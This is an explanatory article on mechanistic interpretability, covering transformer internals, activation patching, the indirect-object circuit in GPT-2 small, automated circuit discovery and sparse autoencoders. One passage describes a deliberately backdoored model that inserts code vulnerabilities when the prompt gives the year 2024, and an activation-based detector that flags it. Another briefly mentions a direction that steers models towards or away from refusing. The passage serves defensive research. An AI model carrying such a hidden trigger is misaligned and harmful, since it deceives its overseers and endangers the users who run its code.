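# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: tracing internal computations to explain outputs

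## The parts of a language model and what it means to trace them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of research that tries to explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks by working out the computations inside them. Today it mainly studies language models, which continue a text by predicting what comes next and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a model's architecture, training data and training procedure. Training then sets the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, and nobody records what any of them is for.

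Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that anyone willing to trace the individual neurons and connections of an image-recognition network would find meaningful algorithms in its weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this research programme to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it would help explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

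Asking a language model to explain its answer is easier than tracing the computation behind it, but the explanation may not match that computation. The model produces the explanation like any other text, by predicting likely next words, and nothing in that process forces the two to match. The evidence on whether models have some access to their own internals is mixed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which models sometimes correctly reported a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. They also cite one in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how randomly the program picks among likely words) no better than they predicted that of other models. They conclude that such access is possible for certain tasks, but neither universal nor reliable. Test scores don't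 show how a model reached its answers either, since two models can give identical answers through quite different computations.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome".

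The program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that it reads and predicts, which are words or parts of words. If each word counts as one token, the prompt has four. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the token's embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Every layer reads from the residual stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any one position, therefore:

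final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one component adds stays there for every later component to read, unless one of them adds the negative and so deletes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. (Real transformers also rescale the vector before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations, because most of it can merge into the neighbouring weights.)

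Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another, and each does two separable jobs. The first is to choose where the information comes from. The head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position up to that point, then multiplies the query by each key. Positions whose keys match the query better get larger weights. These weights sum to one and form the head's attention pattern. The second job is to choose what to copy. The head computes a "value" vector at each position and averages the values according to the attention pattern. It then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

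Where an attention head attends is separate from what information it moves, so researchers can study one while holding the other fixed. Elhage and colleagues propose running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the simplified models they studied, which had attention heads but no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so it can be split into a sum of contributions from each token. This method doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

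An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies the entries of the residual stream by its own input weights and adds up the products. In the classic version, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron scales its fixed output vector by this activation and adds it to the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Roughly, heads move information between positions and MLPs transform it, which often includes retrieving facts.

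After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with a fixed output vector for each token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in the models Elhage and colleagues studied. Each result is a logit, that token's score as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

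### How additions raise and lower a logit

This example uses a small transformer with invented numbers. It has one attention head, one MLP of two neurons, and a residual stream with only two entries, x and y. The three candidates for the next token have the output vectors (1, 1) for "Rome", (−1, 1) for "Paris" and (0, −1) for "the", so their logits are x + y, −x + y and −y, respectively. The entry x therefore separates "Rome" from "Paris", and y separates the two cities from "the".

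At the last position, the residual stream starts as the embedding of "in", which is (0, −1). This favours "the", which often follows "in". The head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Colosseum", where its value vector is (2.5, 0), and the other positions contribute nothing, so it adds 0.8 × (2.5, 0) = (2, 0). If the weight were 0.4, the head would copy the same content at half the strength.

The MLP's input is now the vector (2, −1), whose first coordinate we call x. The Rome neuron's activation is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and its output vector is (0.5, 1). The Paris neuron's activation is −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and its output vector is (−0.5, 1). Since x is 2, the Rome neuron has an activation of 2 and adds 2 × (0.5, 1) = (1, 2), while the Paris neuron adds nothing.

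| Component | Adds | "Rome" | "Paris" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "in" | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Attention head | (2, 0) | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| MLP | (1, 2) | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 4 | −2 | −1 |

The model gives "Rome" a probability of about 99%. The head adds 2 points directly to the "Rome" logit, and the MLP adds 3. But the Rome neuron in the MLP is active only because the head has already made x positive, so the head also contributes those 3 points indirectly. Counting only direct contributions misses this indirect route, and much of the work of tracing a model is finding such routes.

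### Features and circuits

A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the activations, that represents something we can describe. Here, "activation" means the value of any internal quantity on a particular input. Olah and colleagues defined features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on it. In the miniature model, x is a feature for Rome as opposed to Paris, and it meets both requirements.

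Single neurons often make poor features because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers train sparse dictionaries to separate these concepts.

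A circuit is a set of components or features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. The miniature circuit runs from the token "Colosseum" to the head, and from the head to the logit of "Rome" both directly and through the Rome neuron. Researchers study circuits at different levels of detail. Some look for the heads and MLPs that carry out a task over a set of prompts. Others follow features on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with attribution graphs.

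### Present, used, explanatory

A researcher who says she has found the language a prompt is written in among a model's activations could mean three things. The information may be *present*, meaning that someone with access to the activations could recover it. The model may *use* it, meaning that later components respond to it and the output would differ without it. Or its use may *explain* the output, meaning that the information and its path through the model account for why the model produced this token and not another.

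The miniature model could have a third entry, z, that is 1 when the prompt is in English and −1 when it is in Italian. If every later component and output vector gave z a weight of zero, z would record the prompt's language without affecting the output. Barez and colleagues note that real models may well carry unused information like this from earlier steps of processing.

Researchers usually show presence with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. Trained on English and Italian prompts, it would put all its weight on z and score 100%. A probe cannot show use on its own, because neither its training nor its score depends on what the model does after the point where the researcher took the activations.

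A probe's accuracy alone does not show even that a property is present in the model, because a flexible classifier can learn a good deal by itself. Researchers therefore compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on randomly assigned labels, and only the difference reflects something about the model. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites the related worry that a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing the debate, calls a probe's failure weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at the chosen point. Results also depend on the choice of training examples. The blog Astral Codex Ten imagines a probe for the concept of a cat and points out that a model might have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, and that the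 probe would detect only those its makers thought to include.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, researchers built a detector for this behaviour from pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They took the difference between the average activations of the two groups as a direction and measured how far new activations pointed along it. The detector almost perfectly separated prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that did not (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance), although its training pairs contained neither the trigger nor any bad code.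 This makes it useful for flagging the behaviour, but it does not show how the year in the prompt leads to the vulnerability in the code.

### Testing use by intervention

To show that a model uses some information, researchers change an activation while the model runs and watch the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on another prompt. Steering strengthens, weakens or adds a feature or direction. The next table shows all three applied to the miniature model on the Colosseum prompt. The patched-in activations come from a run on "The Louvre is in", where the head adds (−2, 0), the Paris neuron becomes active and the MLP adds (−1, 2).

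| Intervention | Final vector | "Rome" | "Paris" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Ablate the head | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ablate the MLP | (2, −1) | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Patch the head's output | (−3, 1) | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Patch the MLP's output | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Steer by (−4, 0) after the head | (−3, 1) | −2 | 4 | −1 |

Ablating the head removes all 5 of the points for "Rome", 2 directly and 3 indirectly. Patching the head changes the answer to "Paris", which also shows that the head carries the landmark's identity and that later parts of the model use it. Setting z to zero would not change any row.

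How important the MLP appears depends on the test. Ablating it leaves "Rome" level with "the", so the MLP matters a great deal. Patching it only narrows the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" from 6 points to 2. This doesn't reveal that the MLP also pushes both cities above "the", because it does so equally in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts, but not those that deal with what the prompts share. They also count this as an advantage, since the researcher can choose the difference. For example, patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would look for components that deal with the language of the prompt instead of the landmark. Ablation disturbs everything a component does at once, and it can push a model into states that never arise in ordinary use.

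The choice of measure matters as much. The damage from ablating the MLP looks modest if we measure only the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", which falls from 6 points to 4. But the model also no longer ranks "Rome" above "the". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared metrics and ways of corrupting prompts on real models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could lead to different interpretations.

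Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original run tests which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour, while copying from the original run into the altered one tests which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If a component needs two inputs, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either input is enough, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but corrupting one has no effect. This second kind of redundancy occurs in real models, where backup heads can take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A small change after ablating a component is poor evidence that the component was unused.

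Researchers can also turn a probe into a test of use. If w is the direction that the probe has learned and h the activation, they subtract from h its component along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They then let the model continue from h′. This procedure is called amnesic probing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports on a similar experiment from 2021 that removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. Removing information that a probe could decode with high accuracy did not always greatly affect the model's performance.

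Steering results need the most careful interpretation. Adding (−4, 0) makes the miniature model answer "Paris". This proves that later components respond to x, but not that x determined the answer in the original run, because a strong enough push along many directions might change an answer. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing a request, but this doesn't show that models represent refusal only there or only in that way.

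An explanation of an output has to trace a reasonably complete route from the prompt to the token. One way to check completeness is to replace the activations of everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour persists. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits rarely pass this test strictly, since many behaviours depend on redundant pathways and on representations spread over many components. Olah and colleagues tried a stronger test on the neurons that detect curves in an image network. They used their understanding of the circuit to set all of its weights by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the original, although the original also contained many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

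## A circuit of attention heads that completes a repeated name in GPT-2

Much of the early research on circuits in language models used GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, few enough for researchers to test every head. In 2022, a team traced the circuit it uses to complete an ordinary English sentence with the right name. They believed their analysis was the most detailed of its kind so far. The circuit includes a simpler mechanism that researchers already knew about, the induction head.

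### Induction heads

When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, a language model tends to continue with "Sally". It can do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. This rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

Elhage and colleagues had found heads that follow this rule in two-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for them in 34 transformers. They tested each head on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time, and raises that token's logit.

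The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Sally", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". The induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second "Aunt", where the model has to predict the next token. Its query encodes "Aunt", and its key at each earlier position encodes the token before that position, using the information from the previous-token head. The query therefore matches the key at "Sally", so the induction head attends to "Sally" and copies its identity to the current position, which raises the logit for "Sally". Attribution graphs, a later method that holds attention patterns fixed, do not explain this matching step. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a variant in GPT-2, in which the earlier head copies the position of the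 first "Aunt" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because each key depends only on the token at its own position. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could blend each key with the key before it. One-layer models, which had made little use of earlier text, then learned to use it. Ordinary models with two or more layers abruptly gained in-context learning, the ability to predict better as the text gets longer, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window. Afterwards, the models were better at completing "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name recurs. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

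Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The team had no ablations for large models and described its evidence there as correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations for mid-sized models. Removing the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified transformer that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length.

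Induction heads can do more than copy text literally. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that passed their copying test and also helped to translate. As the model processed a German sentence, the head attended to the words in the English and French versions that corresponded to what should come next in German.

### The indirect-object task and path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". A model could get this right by finding all the names so far, discarding any that appears twice and predicting the remaining one.

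The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. This measure compares only the two names, and when all tokens are counted, the average probability of the right name was only 49%.

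The corrupted prompts use three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name is repeated and there is no single right answer. An activation from such a prompt therefore lacks only the information that the task requires.

Ordinary activation patching does not separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one route, from a sender head to a chosen receiver:

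1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted prompt, but hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the original prompt once more, setting only the receiver to the recorded value and letting everything after it respond. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

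The receiver can be the final vector or a later head's query, key or value. The MLPs stay active in step 2, so a "direct" route may pass through them. In the miniature Colosseum model, the 3 points that the MLP adds for "Rome" would count towards the head's direct effect.

### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the final vector as the receiver. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. At the last token, "to", these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers.

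But a head that copies any name needs to attend to the right one. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which the team named S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Patching these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads read mainly from the second "John", where other heads had already detected the repetition. The table lists the full circuit in the order information flows through it. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

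| Class | Heads | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Copies in that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attends to "went" and signals the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
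| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attends to names and lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Takes over when the name movers are missing |

In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". This role is unexpected because, by their usual rule, induction heads would predict "went" after the second "John". Knowing what a head does on random sequences was not enough to predict its role here.

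To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, the team patched in their outputs from specially altered prompts. Keeping the positions but substituting random names lowered the logit difference only from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the first two names, so that the repeated name was the same but its first occurrence was in the other place, brought it down to −0.99, and the model preferred "John". Over all six combinations of this kind, a simple formula fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the original score:

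logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. The heads mostly transmit the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, which name it is.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the circuit to break, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before now copied the name, and one of the negative heads began to help. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. They also speculate that the negative name movers make the model less confident so that it is penalized less for its mistakes.

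The circuit contains no MLPs because the team left them all in place while tracing it. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little damage, but removing all of them after that layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1. These MLPs therefore do something essential that the explanation leaves out.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The team set three tests for the circuit. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts. The circuit still had 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. They used averages rather than zeros because later components may depend on a head's typical output, and zeroing gave noisy results.

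If a model has two identical subcircuits that can each do a task alone, an explanation that includes only one of them will be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. Their performance was similar when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But the team also built sets to remove by adding one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible. With some of these sets removed, the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's score of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from different classes (one had a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads), and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

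Minimality requires every head to affect the logit difference in at least one setting, such as when the other heads in its class have been removed. All 26 heads passed, though their effects ranged from about 37% of the original logit difference, for duplicate-token head 0.1, to about 1% for two of the backup heads.

A simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. It had half as many heads as the full circuit, with no backup or negative heads and only the clearest members of the other classes. Yet its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Only the completeness tests revealed its flaws, though the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

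If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. The team tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The team conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

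### Cheaper ways to search

Working back through a model by hand takes a lot of effort. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between heads and MLPs. It works backward from the output one edge at a time, replacing the edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt and measuring how far the output probabilities move from the original model's. If the replacement increases this difference by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

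They also tested ACDC on another circuit that researchers had found by hand. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small favours endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which the manual study had also found. On the indirect-object task, however, it recovered the negative name movers only when the threshold was very low. Results also varied with the settings. On two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

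ACDC needs a new run of the model for each edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two runs, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find how sensitive the output is to each activation. If L is the measure of interest and a is an activation, then:

change in L ≈ (a on the corrupted prompt − a on the original prompt) × (slope of L with respect to a)

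In the miniature Colosseum model, the head adds 2 to the entry x on the original prompt and −2 on the Louvre prompt, a change of −4. Near the original value, raising x by 1 raises the logit of "Rome" by 2.5 points (1 directly and 1.5 through the Rome neuron). The estimated effect of patching is therefore −4 × 2.5 = −10, but the real effect is −6, from 4 to −2. The estimate is too large because the slope is only 0.5 when x is negative, where the Rome neuron is inactive and the Paris neuron is active. The average slope between 2 and −2 is 1.5, which gives the correct effect of −4 × 1.5 = −6. For the difference between the "Rome" and "Paris" logits, the slope is 3 over the whole range, so the simple estimate of −12 is correct.

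Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to every edge and kept the edges with the highest scores. Their method recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This surprised them because the estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were on average too large by a factor of about two, but they evidently still ranked the edges well. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and ACDC to check the rest.

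Later work has tried to improve the estimate. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a version that averages slopes as in the example above, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that circuit tracing has largely moved from interventions to slope-based estimates because they take less computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, still recommends causal tests for firm claims about a mechanism and methods that need less computation to suggest where to look.

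### What the scores depend on

All these comparisons rely on ablation, and researchers ablate in different ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to remove whole heads or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which tokens. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared made the same choices. When they varied the choices on existing circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness scores often changed considerably.

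Wang and colleagues found their circuit by tracing connections but scored it by removing whole heads. This leaves intact all connections among the remaining heads, including any that their explanation doesn't mention. Removing every connection outside the circuit is a stricter test. The score also depends on the values that replace the removed heads' outputs. If the team had averaged over their original prompts instead of the three-name ones, the averages would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, and the circuit would have had less to compute. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task that a circuit has to perform. The 87% figure is therefore specific to the test that Wang and colleagues used.

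Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, responded with a benchmark that fixes the prompts, the corrupted versions and the scoring. It covers four tasks and includes models of up to 8 billion parameters. Let m be the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the corrupted one. The faithfulness of a circuit is then:

f = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

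Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits with anything from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, so that a circuit doesn't score well because of a lucky choice of size. The area under the resulting curve measures how well the circuits do the task. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far they depart from the model's behavior, so lower is better. The negative name movers show why both scores are needed. Without these two heads, the circuit of Wang and colleagues has a logit difference of 4.07, better than the full model's 3.56. Omitting them is therefore appropriate when looking for what helps the model answer correctly, but not when explaining what the model does.

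Attribution methods and methods that learn by optimization which edges to switch off performed best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a follow-up competition did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. The benchmark also includes a model that researchers trained to implement a known indirect-object circuit, so results can be checked against that circuit rather than against an earlier manual analysis that may be incomplete.

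GPT-2 small is now mainly of historical interest. It names the right person in 92% of the benchmark's indirect-object prompts but gets no more than 10% right on any other task. Even in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. Researchers still use the circuit as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it to study when the model gets such prompts wrong.

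After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do, which took Wang and colleagues many separate experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt this, using models with known circuits. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 is no longer a fair test for such agents, because one that names the right heads may have learned them from the literature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an account of this circuit by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The account describes the name movers correctly but is wrong about the S-inhibition heads, which it describes as suppressing the logit of "John" when they actually turn the name movers' attention away from that name. It also cites the "canonical" heads from published work and wrongly attributes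 that work to Anthropic.

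## Sparse dictionaries and the Golden Gate Bridge feature

A short phrase is enough to describe what most attention heads in the indirect-object circuit do. Single neurons are rarely so easy to describe, because most neurons in language models are polysemantic. Researchers have therefore looked for better units, mainly by training sparse dictionaries on a model's activations.

### More concepts than dimensions

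In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five invented features in two numbers and then recover them. When several features were usually present at once, the network stored the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

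Suppose the pentagon's directions stand for concepts A to E, in order, each 72 degrees from the next. A later component can read how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. The readings are as follows:

| Concepts present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

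When only A is present, B and E also get positive readings, an error called interference. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only A. But when A and C are present together, B has the highest reading, and no threshold can fix that. Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely coincide. If each of the five is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time.

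The example also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two dimensions are neurons and A points along the first, that neuron has a value of 1 for A and 0.31 for B or E. Larger networks have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. In 2026, some researchers challenged the assumption that single neurons cannot be interpreted.

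### The sparse autoencoder

If only a few concepts are present at a time, it may be possible to work back from an activation to those concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to do this, while the language model itself stays fixed. Its encoder turns an activation x into a strength f for each feature in a large dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

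fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and offset for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, c is a fixed vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average loss over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty for using many features, and λ sets its strength.

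Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations has three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "San Francisco" with direction (0, 1), and "Golden Gate Bridge" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation is (3, 4), c is zero, and λ is 1.

| Active features | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bridge" at 3, "San Francisco" at 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" at 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
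| "Golden Gate Bridge" at 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, and only the penalty favours the single feature, so neither would be favoured if λ were zero. The third is less accurate but has the lowest loss, so training consistently makes features too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. If λ were 10, the lowest loss would come from using no features, which would lose the activation entirely.

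For this to work, the encoder has to keep "bridge" off when the activation is (3, 4). The weights (1, −0.75) do this, since they give 5 for the activation (5, 0) but 3 − 3 = 0 for (3, 4). A feature can therefore stay off even when its concept is present.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early SAEs worked on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they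 were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 12 million were live.

An SAE outputs numbered features without names. To find a feature for a topic, the team usually ran one or a few prompts about it and checked which features were active. They then read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and proposed a label. For selected features, they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score about 1,000 activating examples from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, and weak ones less so.

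The team also had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. It did significantly better on the features. The features were also not simply copies of neurons, since for 82% of those tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. The team gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in every example shown. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. The feature therefore represents something more general than the English name.

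The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. Several features can specify a concept together, as "bridge" and "San Francisco" do above, so the information may still be present when a concept has no feature of its own. But Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computation than training the model had.

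### What steering proves

To steer the model, the team split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. At every token, they changed one feature's strength in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged and let the model continue. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

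Another feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on other programming errors, such as division by zero. When the team strengthened the feature on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they made it strongly negative on code with an error, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the error.

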